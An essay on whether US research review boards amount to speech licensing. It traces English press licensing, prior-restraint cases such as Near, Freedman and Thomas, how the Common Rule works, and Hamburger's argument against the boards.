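# Research Review Boards, Licensing and the Charge of Censorship

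## What review boards do and what prior restraint means

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on people in the United States before it begins. Its members read the researcher's plan, weigh the risks to participants, and then approve the plan, refuse it or ask for changes. Supporters see the boards as an ordinary safety measure, much like the approval of new drugs, while critics, many of them social scientists, see them as censors. The same dispute has since arisen over artificial intelligence, where some people propose requiring companies to get government permission before training a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

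A political scientist who wants to ask voters which party they support and why must first go to her university's review board, although a newspaper reporter can ask the same voters the same questions without permission. (Federal rules exempt many surveys, but universities commonly have someone other than the researcher decide whether an exemption applies.) The legal scholar Philip Hamburger (2004) opens his attack on the boards in *The New Censorship* with this case, objecting that a professor needs permission to ask a few questions about politics as well as to run a risky experiment on the body. He argues that this is licensing of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids when it bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press".

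The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool made the complaint before Hamburger, calling the proposed federal rules a "prior restraint" in 1979. This is the legal term for a bar on speech before it occurs. The label irritated defenders of the boards. Robert Levine, who wrote a widely used book on research ethics, wished people would apply it to the boards only in its proper sense. That sense comes from a long dispute over printing, while the boards began in medicine.

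### Where the boards came from

The federal government began using review boards for its own scientists in the 1950s. In 1966 the Surgeon General extended prior review to every Public Health Service research grant that involved people and introduced the "assurance", an institution's written promise to follow the rules in return for the money. The same year the physician Henry Beecher published an article on medical studies in which researchers had put patients at risk without properly asking for their consent.

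In 1972 the *New York Times* exposed the Tuskegee study. Since the early 1930s, researchers had watched the course of untreated syphilis in black men in Macon County, Alabama. They told the men that the research was free medical treatment. When penicillin became generally available after the Second World War, they did not give it to the men or tell them about it. Federal regulations followed in the 1970s and developed into the Common Rule, which now sets out when research on people needs a board's approval. Hamburger accepts that such research has injured and killed people. He objects to the remedy because the government could have chosen one that did not require permission in advance. Beecher and the *Times* had written about medical studies, but the regulations also covered interviews and questionnaires.

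Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are local committees that review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which is DNA or RNA that researchers have joined together or made in the laboratory. They follow guidelines that the National Institutes of Health first issued in 1976. An IRB mainly protects the volunteers in a study, who can read a consent form and decline to sign it. IBCs deal with a different risk, because a dangerous microbe that escapes from a laboratory may infect people who have never heard of the experiment, and it would be impractical to ask them all for consent.

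### Licensing of the press

In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, a printer needed official permission for each book. A 1637 decree by the Star Chamber, a royal court, divided the reading by subject among judges, bishops, the Earl Marshal and university officials, with the bishops and university officials licensing works of divinity, medicine, philosophy and poetry. According to Hamburger, these men granted more licences than they refused, sometimes after striking out passages. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 but soon set up its own licensing system, which John Milton attacked in *Areopagitica* (1644), calling for "the Liberty of unlicens'd Printing". The Printing Act of 1662 tightened licensing again. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Act regulated who could print and who could sell as well as what they printed, and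 an official could suppress anything he found heretical, seditious or merely "offensive".

English press licensing ended in 1695, after John Locke had joined the protests against it, but authors could still go to prison for what they published. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s generations of Americans used to learn law, based his definition of press freedom on that arrangement. He wrote that liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that a man who published something illegal "must take the consequence of his own temerity".

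American courts have long thought Blackstone's definition too narrow, because a state could leave printers alone and then jail them for harmless pamphlets, which would defeat the purpose of press freedom. Courts now limit punishment after publication too, but they still share his particular hostility to restraint in advance. Three Supreme Court cases outline their approach.

In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clear example of a licensing law. Griffin, a town in Georgia, made it an offence to hand out literature of any kind without the City Manager's written permission. Alma Lovell handed out religious tracts without applying for a permit, because she believed that God had sent her and that asking would be disobedience. A local court fined her fifty dollars, with fifty days in jail if she did not pay. The town argued that it needed to control litter,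 and that Lovell could not complain of being refused a permit when she had never applied for one. The Court held the whole ordinance void because it covered all literature at every time and place, which the need to control litter could not explain. Since the ordinance was void, Lovell had not needed to apply. A person may therefore ignore a licensing law of this kind and challenge it if prosecuted.

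Seven years earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court had applied the principle to court orders as well as licences. A Minnesota statute allowed a judge to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, an antisemitic scandal sheet in Minneapolis that had accused the police chief of graft and of dealings with gangsters. The burden was on the publisher to prove that the accusations were true and that he had printed them with good motives. The trial judge banned the paper permanently. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the procedure "of the essence of censorship", even though a judge ran it, and said that officials with a grievance should sue for libel. He allowed exceptions, including the sailing dates of troopships, obscenity and incitement to violence.

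The government tried to use the military exception in 1971, when the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Judge James Oakes (1982), who sat on the appeals court and voted for the *Times*, describes the case in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers*. The history ran to 7,000 pages and covered nothing after 1968, and the government admitted that it had over-classified some of the material. Oakes's court ruled against the newspaper by five votes to three. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), sided with the press, six to three. The majority held that there is a heavy presumption against the validity of any prior restraint, and that the government had not overcome it. The ruling did not settle whether prosecutors could charge the newspapers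 afterwards under the espionage laws.

### Why a licence is thought worse than a prosecution

There are three ways the law could deal with a pamphlet that accuses a mayor of theft. If it relies on later punishment, the author prints the pamphlet and the town reads it before the mayor sues or a prosecutor brings charges. Alternatively, someone could persuade a judge to issue an injunction, a court order that forbids this author to print this pamphlet but doesn't restrict other authors. Under a licensing law, every author must submit every pamphlet to an official and wait for approval before printing it.

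Lawyers usually call both injunctions and licensing "prior restraint", and Oakes defines the term broadly enough to cover both, as any official restriction on a communication before publication. Hamburger wants to separate them, because an injunction stops somebody who was free to speak, while a licensing law bars everyone from speaking until they get permission.

Much of the case against licensing rests on that default. A pamphlet keeps circulating while a prosecutor delays, but a licensor who is slow, ill or unwilling to decide suppresses it without giving a reason. Licensing also shifts the burden of going to court from the prosecutor, who must make his case before a judge, to the author, who must find a lawyer if the licensor refuses. The licensor is not neutral either. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that "the censor's business is to censor", and a censor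 may well care less about free expression than an independent court would.

Chief Justice Earl Warren had described the procedural problem four years earlier, in his dissent in *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961). In that case the U.S. Supreme Court declined to strike down a rule that exhibitors submit every film for inspection. Warren wrote that the censor is both prosecutor and judge, follows no rules of evidence, usually hears no evidence, and answers to no jury. He also noted that Chicago's censors had banned newsreels of the city's own police shooting at labour pickets, refused licences before the war to films critical of Nazi Germany, and cut the birth of a buffalo from a Walt Disney nature film. Warren was picking the worst cases, so they do not show how often the censors went wrong.

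It is hard to know how often any licensing scheme suppresses speech it should have allowed. After a prosecution, people can read the words and judge whether the state overreacted. Under prior restraint, as the free-speech group FIRE points out in *How and why the Constitution does not allow prior restraint*, the public never learns what the government kept from it. An author who expects a refusal may not write a pamphlet at all, leaving no record of what was lost.

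The constitutional scholar Paul Freund argued in 1951 that courts should judge each restraint, licensing included, by how it works in practice and not condemn the whole category. Oakes concedes that the threat of punishment also silences people, but he likes the reply of the law professor Alexander Bickel: "A criminal statute chills, prior restraint freezes." That does not quite answer the objection, because an author who faces ten years in prison for wrongly guessing that he may publish might prefer an official who tells him beforehand. Whether licensing is worse than the threat of punishment therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the official must answer and who can overrule him.

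### The *Freedman* safeguards

Maryland required a licence for every film. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. The First Amendment Encyclopedia, in its entry *Freedman v. Maryland*, calls the film unobjectionable, and the state itself conceded that the board would have passed it. Freedman was fighting the procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that a state may require exhibitors to submit films in advance only under these conditions:

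- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court himself. Any ban in the meantime may only hold things as they are, for the shortest time a sound decision allows.
- A court must give a final decision promptly, because only a judge who has heard both sides can impose a lasting ban.

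Maryland's procedure failed on every count. The exhibitor had to start the lawsuit, the ban lasted as long as the lawsuit did, and the law set no deadline for the board or the courts. In the one reported case that showed the timing, a film waited four months for a first judgment and six for final clearance, by which time its audience might have gone. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, and those cases covered only the exhibitors who thought one film worth a lawsuit.

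The justices pointed to New York's law on obscene books as a workable model. It provided for a hearing within one day after the two sides had joined issue and a ruling within two days after the hearing. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black voted for Freedman, but they thought any film censor was unlawful, however fast he worked.

### Permits that ignore content

Chicago's Park District required a permit for any event of more than fifty people. A group that wanted to hold rallies for legal marijuana, and had won some permits and lost others, argued that the scheme needed the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The rule applied to the "picnicker and soccer-player" as much as to the political activist. The thirteen grounds for refusal, such as an incomplete form, unpaid damage from an earlier event, a double booking, or an unreasonable danger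 to health or safety, had nothing to do with what anyone meant to say.

The constitutional requirements are less strict for a content-neutral permit of this kind. The city need not go to court whenever it refuses one, and it does not carry the censor's burden of proof. It must still have standards definite enough to guide the official, and a court must be able to review the decision effectively. Otherwise, an official could refuse a permit because of the message and give damage to the grass as the reason. Chicago's rules met these requirements because the city had to decide within 28 days at most and explain any refusal in writing, and an applicant could appeal to the superintendent and then to a state court. The permit must also meet the general test for rules on the time, place and manner of speech by serving a significant public interest, restricting no more than it needs to, and leaving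 people other good ways to communicate.

Most licences meet neither test, because they govern conduct. The Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs a company may sell, and few people would call that censorship. But a law against a physical act can also abridge speech. Hamburger contrasts a law against burning cloth, which regulates conduct, with a law against burning the flag, which abridges speech because it singles out the same physical act for what it expresses.

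When a law that regulates conduct incidentally restricts expression, courts apply a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. The law stands if it lies within the government's powers, furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and limits expression no more than that interest requires. If the government's concern is the message, courts demand a much stronger justification. Research often combines conduct and expression. For example, a physician who injects a volunteer with a trial drug also asks him how he feels, writes down the answer and hopes to publish it.

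## How an institutional review board grants or refuses permission

Suppose a political scientist wants to interview two hundred adults about which party they support and why, and a physician at the same university's hospital wants to test a new blood-pressure drug on patients. Both have federal grants, so both must follow the Common Rule (45 CFR Part 46). Its text as of June 2026 appears in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The physician must also follow similar Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, which apply to drug trials regardless of who funds them. If the political scientist had no grant, the Common Rule would not cover her interviews, but her university's own policy still might. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* makes this point about studies without federal support.

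### What counts as research on a human subject

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or biological samples she uses. Talking to someone counts as interaction, so the rule covers the political scientist who asks questions as well as the physician who gives pills. A historian who reads the letters of long-dead voters has no human subjects.

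The definition excludes some activities, including public-health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security operations. Since a revision in 2017, it has also excluded journalism, oral history, biography and similar work that focuses directly on the particular people it describes. In draft guidance issued in 2018, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained that this last exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not the academic field. A biographer may set out to show that a senator does not deserve his good reputation, and it would make no sense to tell her to minimise the risk to him. But a scholar who collects information about individuals in order to generalise about a population may well be doing research. The political scientist is studying these two hundred people to learn about voters in general, so the exclusion does not cover her work.

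By that reasoning, a newspaper's opinion poll also looks like research, since it generalises about voters. The newspaper needs no board because no federal agency funds or regulates its polling. Hamburger's contrast between the professor and the reporter therefore depends at least as much on the university's federal funding as on any difference in what they ask.

### Who decides that a study is exempt

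The rule exempts eight categories of research from most of its requirements. The drug trial fits none of them. Interviews with adults usually qualify, because they need to meet only one of three conditions:

- The researcher records the answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone.
- Disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
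- The answers do identify people, but the board has carried out a "limited review" and found the protections for privacy and confidentiality adequate.

The political scientist easily meets the first condition if she leaves out names and other identifying details. If she keeps them, somebody has to judge whether a leak would hurt anyone, and a party preference that is harmless in one town could get someone fired in another. The exemption does not cover interviews with children or studies aimed at prisoners. A separate exemption covers brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree to take part, such as playing an online game. If she wanted to show voters a fake campaign leaflet, she could use that exemption only if they had agreed beforehand that she might mislead them.

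The regulation does not specify who makes these judgments and, according to HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, does not require that anyone besides the researcher be involved. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the rule, recommends that researchers not decide alone, because they have an interest in the answer. OHRP would accept a checklist of yes-or-no questions that a researcher could fill in and file, then start work immediately without waiting for anyone to read it.

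Universities have often been more cautious. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* cites the federal recommendation as the reason for keeping these decisions in its compliance office. Purdue University's *Exemption Determinations* allows for a decision tree that researchers complete themselves, but otherwise leaves the decision to the review office. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval*, reviewers may ask for changes before they agree that a study is exempt. Ohio State University's *Exempt Research* says the office can turn down a request for exempt status and typically takes about three weeks to answer.

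Four policies may not represent American universities as a whole, but they show how an exemption can turn into something a researcher applies for. Handling exemptions is also a large part of what review offices do. In *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, an official at the university in Albany, New York, reports that most studies there are eligible for exemption and that they make up the bulk of her office's work. Critics can fairly say that the political scientist is still waiting for permission. The federal rule would have let her start the same afternoon, but her university, acting on federal advice, made her wait.

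### Review by one member or by the full board

Suppose she adds some seventeen-year-olds who will soon vote for the first time. In most states they are legally children, so she loses the exemption. Her study may still qualify for expedited review, which covers studies that pose no more than minimal risk and fall within categories that HHS lists. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine physical or psychological examination. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can handle an expedited review without a meeting. They may approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can refuse it.

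The drug trial goes to the full board because a new drug carries more than everyday risk. A board must have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one who works mainly in science, at least one who works mainly outside it, and at least one who has no connection with the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board may invite outside experts, who do not vote.

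A majority of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve. A board of five could therefore meet with three members, two of whom could approve or stop the physician's trial.

### What the board must find

Before it approves a study, the board must determine that it meets all the criteria in section 46.111:

- The design minimises risks to subjects, where possible by using tests that patients would undergo anyway.
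- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits for the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce.
- The selection of subjects is fair.
- The researcher will obtain and document informed consent, unless the rules allow the board to waive this.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data for signs of harm and for protecting privacy.
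- The study has extra safeguards if it involves children, prisoners or others who are vulnerable to pressure.

To apply the criteria to the drug trial, the board has to consider the dose, which patients are too frail to take part, and who will monitor the results. The consent form must state which procedures are experimental, what risks the physician can foresee, what other treatments exist, and whether injured patients will get care or compensation. It must also state that patients can leave at any time without penalty, and it may not include a waiver of their right to sue for negligence.

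The same criteria matter much less for the interviews, where the main danger is that someone's answers will leak. A signed consent form can add to that risk, because it may be the only document linking a voter to the study. If so, the board may waive the signature requirement and let each voter decide whether to sign.

A board can approve a study, refuse it, or require changes before approving it. The rule does not list the changes a board may demand. A board might have a physician exclude patients with kidney disease, or have a political scientist reword a question or store names separately from answers. It can also require that subjects receive more information than the rule prescribes, and it can send someone to watch the researcher obtain consent or carry out the study.

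Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as among the risks for which it is responsible. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. If the interviews might teach a party how to frighten voters, or the new drug might strain the Medicare budget, the board should not count that against the study. The FDA's criteria, reproduced on FindLaw, contain the same instruction, so it applies to the drug trial too.

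This instruction gives researchers some protection from a board that dislikes where their conclusions might lead, which is what people usually fear from a censor. It also makes an IRB the wrong body to ask whether a discovery could help somebody build a weapon. The criteria cover only risks to subjects, though the rule elsewhere requires prompt reports of unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others".

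The protection is incomplete because the board must still weigh the importance of the knowledge when it decides whether the risks are reasonable. The rule includes no method for measuring importance, so a member who finds the political scientist's question trivial could conclude that even a small risk of embarrassment is too much.

### After approval

The board reviews the physician's trial again at least once a year, and more often if the risk warrants it. The Common Rule alone would let annual review stop once he is only analysing data or collecting follow-up results from patients' ordinary care, but the FDA's rules make no such exception, so his yearly reviews continue. The interviews need no annual review if they went through the expedited or limited procedure, unless the board decides otherwise. A researcher must get the board's approval before changing any study it has approved, except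 when patients face an immediate hazard. One reviewer can approve a minor change.

The board may suspend or end its approval if a researcher departs from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. It must promptly report its decision, with reasons, to the researcher, the university and the federal department. An unexplained death could halt the physician's trial. The political scientist is more likely to have her approval suspended or ended for breaking its terms, for instance by adding questions without asking the board.

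The physician also needs the FDA's agreement. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a federal plan to speed up early drug trials, an application to test a new drug takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it if the agency does nothing. The Common Rule sets no deadline for the review board, and the study cannot start until the board approves it. HHS says that board approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months, but this figure does not separate out the board's share.

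### What a refused researcher can do

If the board votes against the drug trial, it must give the physician its reasons in writing and let him respond in person or in writing. The rule provides no appeal to a court, a federal agency or anyone else outside the board.

The university cannot overrule a refusal. Under section 46.112, its officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that no IRB has approved. This protects subjects from officials who are eager for a grant, but it also means that nobody above the board can correct a mistaken refusal. Because the section refers to "an IRB" and institutions may rely on outside boards, a sympathetic university could perhaps try a second one. The head of a federal department can also waive the rule for particular research if other procedures meet the same ethical principles. The physician has no right to demand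 a second review or a waiver.

The film exhibitors in *Freedman* were entitled to considerably more procedural protection than researchers have before a review board. Unlike a film censor, the board does not have to prove anything to a judge, and the researcher bears the consequences of its delay.

The public sees very little of this. Boards must keep minutes that record the votes, the reasons for refusals and required changes, and a summary of any disputed issues. They must keep their records for at least three years and let federal officials inspect them, but the rule gives no one else access. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018), an article that argues for greater transparency, describes some exceptions and obstacles in its notes. In Maryland, anyone who asks can get the final minutes of a board's meetings within 30 days, with confidential material blacked out. Some courts have shielded board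 records from people who sought them in lawsuits.

The article argues that openness would make boards more consistent and allow scholars to study them. It accepts that some material must stay confidential, which is a serious concern when a file contains a drug company's plans. But secrecy makes it hard to settle the argument about censorship either way. The justices in *Freedman* could look up reported cases against Maryland's film censors. Review boards produce no comparable public record, so an outsider cannot tell whether a board refused a study to protect the people in it or because it objected to the topic. For federally supported clinical trials, the rule requires one consent form to be published, but only after recruitment has closed.

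### The 2017 revision and what has changed since

The Common Rule barely changed between 1991 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Researchers had to comply with the revised version from January 2019, a year later than planned. The revision reduced the work of review by ending annual review for many low-risk studies and no longer requiring boards to examine the grant application as well as the study. Since January 2020, most federally supported projects that involve several American institutions have also had to rely on a single board. The revision introduced "broad consent", which lets people agree to future studies of their stored samples and data without hearing the details of each one.

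The exclusion of oral history ended a long dispute in which historians complained that boards were applying rules meant for the sciences to interviews about the past. The National Coalition for History pressed this argument for years. In 2003 OHRP's Michael Carome seemed to settle the matter when he wrote that oral history in general was not research under the regulations and did not need a board's approval, according to *Historians, OHRP, and IRBs looking for common ground on oral history projects*. He reasoned that "generalizable knowledge" had to mean more than knowledge from which one can generalise, since all scholarship produces that.

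The letter did not end the uncertainty. An opinion posted by Willamette University held that the policy statement attached to the letter was not OHRP guidance, and that recording interviews to build an archive for future research would count as research. The 2017 text is much clearer, although the Oral History Association's *Information about IRBs and Oral History* still discusses how some boards interpret "generalizable knowledge" in graduate students' work. Anthropologists and sociologists gained less, since HHS's draft guidance says that studies of a community's beliefs and customs remain research even when researchers conduct them by living among people and talking to them.

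The core of the rule has not changed since. The June 2026 text lists no amendment after June 2018 to its opening section, which sets out the rule's scope. In October 2024 HHS amended the additional protections for pregnant women, prisoners and children, but Holland & Knight's *HHS OHRP Amends Protections Of Human Research Subjects Rule For Specified Populations* (2024) describes the changes as nonsubstantive. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH updates ‘clinical trial’ definition* reports that the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, stopped treating basic experiments on people as clinical trials for applications from 25 May 2026. This spares researchers some trial requirements but leaves the other rules on clinical research in place.

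Larger changes may come from the FDA, which proposed in 2022 to bring its rules closer to the revised Common Rule but had not finished doing so by April 2026. *Operation TrialBlazer* promises "significant IRB reform". Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) lists as a potential rulemaking a requirement that drug trials at several sites use a single board. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted in June that this would need a formal rule, which can take more than a year. But August slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) list a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance documents, so its status is unclear. A single board would spare drug companies from repeating the same review at every hospital, but its refusal could stop a trial at all of them.

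## Hamburger's argument that review boards license speech

Hamburger thinks the First Amendment is on the side of the political scientist who has to wait for her board. He builds the case from six claims:

1. The First Amendment absolutely bars laws that require a licence for words, spoken or printed.
2. The federal rules on review boards create a system of licensing.
3. Those rules single out speech and the press as the thing to license.
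4. The government imposes the licensing through conditions on its grants and through state negligence law.
5. The injuries that research causes do not justify it.
6. The licensing does serious harm to researchers and to the pursuit of knowledge.

The charge of censorship depends on the first three. If those fail, the boards are not censors, though they may still be slow, expensive or useless.

Hamburger also limits his attack to the Common Rule as it stood in 2004. He sets aside the FDA's separate requirement of board review, and he kept that limit in a follow-up article, "Getting Permission" (2007). So even if he won on every point, the physician with the new blood-pressure drug would still need a board's approval under the FDA's rules.

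Pool had made the same complaint a quarter of a century before Hamburger, when he called the proposed rules a prior restraint in 1979. Federal officials did not take him very seriously. Charles McCarthy, who ran the office that later became OHRP, recalled him as the man who thought "our four pages of fine print" would destroy the First Amendment. Three academics, Harvey Boulay, Richard Goldstein and Betty Zisk, gave Pool a more substantial answer in 1980. They wrote that the courts had rejected the idea of an absolute First Amendment right, and that the subject called for "a complex balancing act". Hamburger tries to get around that answer with his first claim.

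### Whether the ban on licensing words is absolute

Hamburger's absolute rule covers only the licensing of what he calls verbal speech or the press, meaning words, numbers and other language of the kind people have traditionally spoken or printed. He does not say that all speech is beyond regulation.

Hamburger argues from history. At first, press freedom chiefly meant freedom from licensing, and he finds hardly any eighteenth-century writer who thought that the government's needs could outweigh it. Writers had no reason to think so, because the state could punish a harmful book after it appeared. Later courts extended the freedom to cover injunctions, punishment after publication, and expressive acts such as burning a flag. A freedom that broad needed exceptions, so judges began to weigh it against the government's interests. In his view, the exceptions then spread to licensing itself. Judges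 had grouped licences and injunctions together as "prior restraint", and since an injunction is sometimes lawful, a licence came to seem sometimes lawful too.

This lets him explain away the cases that seem to go against him. *Near* allowed the government to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships, but that concerned injunctions. The power to stop one such report does not by itself allow the government to make every newspaper clear its shipping news in advance. *Freedman* tolerated the licensing of films because a film is more than words. Hamburger says that if the soundtrack alone were on an audiotape, no safeguards would let the government license it. *Thomas* was about who gets to use a park.

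However, the justices have not sorted the cases this way. Hamburger admits that in *Freedman* they drew no line between the soundtrack and the pictures. In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), the Court ruled against a city that had refused its auditorium to the musical *Hair*, and said the presumption against prior restraints was "heavier" than the one against criminal penalties. The government can still overcome a heavy presumption. Robert Levine made the same point when he complained about loose use of the term.

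A federal securities law also poses a problem for Hamburger's claim that the ban on licensing is "absolute". Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not sell its shares until a registration statement, which is a written document, is in effect. Hamburger replies that even if this is lawful, it does not follow that the government may license research. That is true, but a single lawful exception would still mean that the ban is not absolute. He would do better to argue that the Act regulates the sale and reaches the document only as part of it, though defenders of the boards could then say much the same about research. Another possible exception is a Puerto Rican rule that required licences for gambling advertisements. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1986, but the challenger had not raised prior restraint and the Court expressed no view on it, so the case does not settle whether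 such licensing is lawful.

Hamburger's best reason for treating licences as special is their effect on citizens. He fears that people who get used to asking permission before they speak will stop thinking of themselves as the government's masters. This is a good argument for a very strong presumption against licensing, but it does not show that no danger could ever be great enough to justify it.

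Hamburger's case against the boards depends little on his absolute rule, because he argues in the alternative that the injuries from research are too modest to overcome even a presumption. A court could reject the rule and still agree with him about the boards, provided it also accepted that their approval is a licence and that what they license is speech.

### Whether a board's approval is a licence

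Hamburger has a strong case that review boards license speech, since a study that needs review may not start until the board agrees. Defenders can point out that boards rarely refuse anything. Levine wrote that a board "nearly never" marks a project as disapproved, since it gives the researcher a chance to withdraw first. Hamburger answers that the Star Chamber's licensors also passed more books than they refused. He cites a study for the National Institutes of Health which found that, in 1995, 73 percent of boards had approved a quarter or fewer of their proposals as submitted. Many of the changes concerned consent forms, and the figure does not separate minor corrections from questions that the researcher had to drop. It does show that permission usually came with conditions, which is enough to make it a licence but not enough to make it censorship.

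The harder objection is that the board licenses a study, while the old censors licensed a book. The political scientist's board reads her plan but need never see her article, and she can write what she likes about voters in the meantime. Hamburger accepts that the federal government does not aim to control publication and that most boards leave that to others. But he argues that licensing research is hard to separate from licensing publication, because many journals will not print work that lacks a board's approval. Boards have also told researchers this when urging them to apply.

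Sometimes a board has objected to the text itself. David Wright, who taught creative writing at the University of Illinois, wrote an essay for the *Kenyon Review* about his class, using invented names for his students. One student had handed in a piece suggesting that he had taken part in a gang killing. The board accused Wright of "bad research practices" for writing about the students without their permission, and the board's chair threatened to prevent publication, according to the head of Wright's department. The board dropped the matter after Wright's colleagues defended him.

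*Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship*, by the sociologist Jack Katz (2007), gives another example from his own university, UCLA. A labour institute there produced a report criticising the health benefits that Indian casinos offered their workers. An advocate for the tribes complained that it had not gone through review, and the board banned its publication.

These two episodes look very much like the older kind of censorship, since in each someone objected to a finished text and tried to keep it from readers. Both come from critics of the boards, who had strong reason to pick the worst cases, and neither critic can say how common such cases are. The Illinois board also stretched the rule a long way, because an essay about one's own class is hardly a systematic investigation. The rule's 2017 text would make the same mistake harder.

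### Whether the rule singles out speech

Hamburger concedes that the government may license dangerous conduct and products, including the sale and even the development of drugs. So he has to show that the Common Rule is a different sort of law, and his attempt to do so is the most original part of his article.

Hamburger in effect asks whether a law would still apply if somebody did the same thing for another purpose. In his example, the government may require a licence to handle monkeys or to give them drugs. It may not require one only from people who handle monkeys for modern scientific research, just as it could not require one only from those who do so for research based on the Bible. Such a law would regulate the pursuit of a certain kind of knowledge rather than the danger.

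Hamburger thinks the Common Rule does this. It applies to research, which it defines by the aim of contributing to "generalizable knowledge". General knowledge is knowledge that a person can state for others to use or test. On Hamburger's reading, the rule covers an inquiry because it may end in a general statement, and general statements are often the ones that matter most.

#### One question and three people who ask it

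Suppose three people at one university each ask forty hospital workers, "Have you ever been drunk at work?", and write each answer next to the worker's name. The university applies the Common Rule to everyone, regardless of funding.

The first is a journalist on the university's magazine who is writing about these forty people. The second works in marketing for the university's health service and wants to know whether to advertise its alcohol clinic on their ward. The third is a sociologist studying whether night shifts lead people to drink. All three ask the question in the same words, and if any of them leaves the notebook on a bus, forty people may lose their jobs.

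The rule does not cover the journalist, because since 2017 it has excluded journalism that focuses directly on the people it describes. It probably does not cover the marketer, who wants to learn about one clinic's likely customers, but she should be a little careful because OHRP has said that hospitals' studies of their own quality can count as research. The sociologist must go to the board for at least a limited review, because she has kept the names and people could lose their jobs over the answers.

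The only relevant difference between the three is what they hope to learn. Hamburger's argument describes well how the rule works. Katz makes the same point from the perspective of the person answering the questions, observing that an essay, a poem or a photograph in the university's museum can betray a confidence and do harm as easily as science can. The 2017 revision sharpened the contrast. It freed many scholars whom the 2004 rule had troubled, but it did so by exempting journalism and biography by name while leaving the search for general knowledge under review.

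#### What the example proves

John Robertson, who defended the boards in articles from 1977 onwards, denied that social scientists get worse treatment than journalists. He accepted that the First Amendment protects research. But he wrote, in a passage Hamburger quotes, that constitutional rights protect people against government interference and are "not entitlements to a particular share of public resources". In his view, reporters and researchers both answer to their employers, and both must accept the terms of any public grant they take. He argued in 1982 that if the government paid newspapers to investigate, it could require a publisher's ethics committee to approve the reporters' techniques.

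Hamburger uses almost the same example to argue the opposite. He imagines a Newspaper Review Board that makes reporters collect signed consent forms, warn people of the dangers of talking to them, and avoid causing worry or upset. He expects everyone to see at once that this would be unconstitutional, even for reporters who had taken federal money. He and Robertson agree that researchers and reporters should be treated alike, but disagree about what conditions the government may attach to a grant. Robertson's comparison implies that a sociologist without a grant has as much freedom as a journalist, which is more than the boards allow her.

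A stronger reply is that a law can take account of a person's purpose without regulating his message. A man who drives strangers for money may need a licence that he would not need to drive his friends, but that licence does not regulate what he says in the car. The Common Rule likewise applies to the sociologist whether she concludes that night shifts cause drinking or that they do not.

The historical evidence on why the government chose this definition is mixed. Laura Stark, who studied the boards for her dissertation, argues that the rules were always meant for social scientists as well as doctors, and that they protected people's "rights not to be researched" even when the research was harmless. Malcolm Feeley (2007) describes her argument in *Response to Comments* and disagrees with it. Her argument helps the boards' defenders, because a right to be left alone has nothing to do with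 anyone's conclusions. But her evidence includes members of Congress in the 1960s who were alarmed that researchers were asking citizens about sex, religion and family life. A politician who does not want people to be asked a certain question is concerned with what the researcher says, even if his motive is to protect their privacy.

Hamburger's argument from the definition also has broad consequences. Nearly every experiment aims at a general statement. If that aim turns an experiment into speech, then any law written specifically for experiments licenses speech, including a law about experimental heart surgery. He accepts this consequence, as the example of the monkeys shows. He also admits that knowledge can perhaps be generalizable before anyone has put it into a statement. An interview involves speech from the start, because the researcher asks a question and the other person answers,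 while surgery leads to speech only later, if at all. The objection is therefore far stronger for interviews, even though the definition may be equally broad in both cases.

#### Judging scholarship

Hamburger also offers evidence that does not depend on the definition. A board must consider whether a study is well designed and how important its results may be. He regards both as judgements about scholarship, which a licensor has no right to make.

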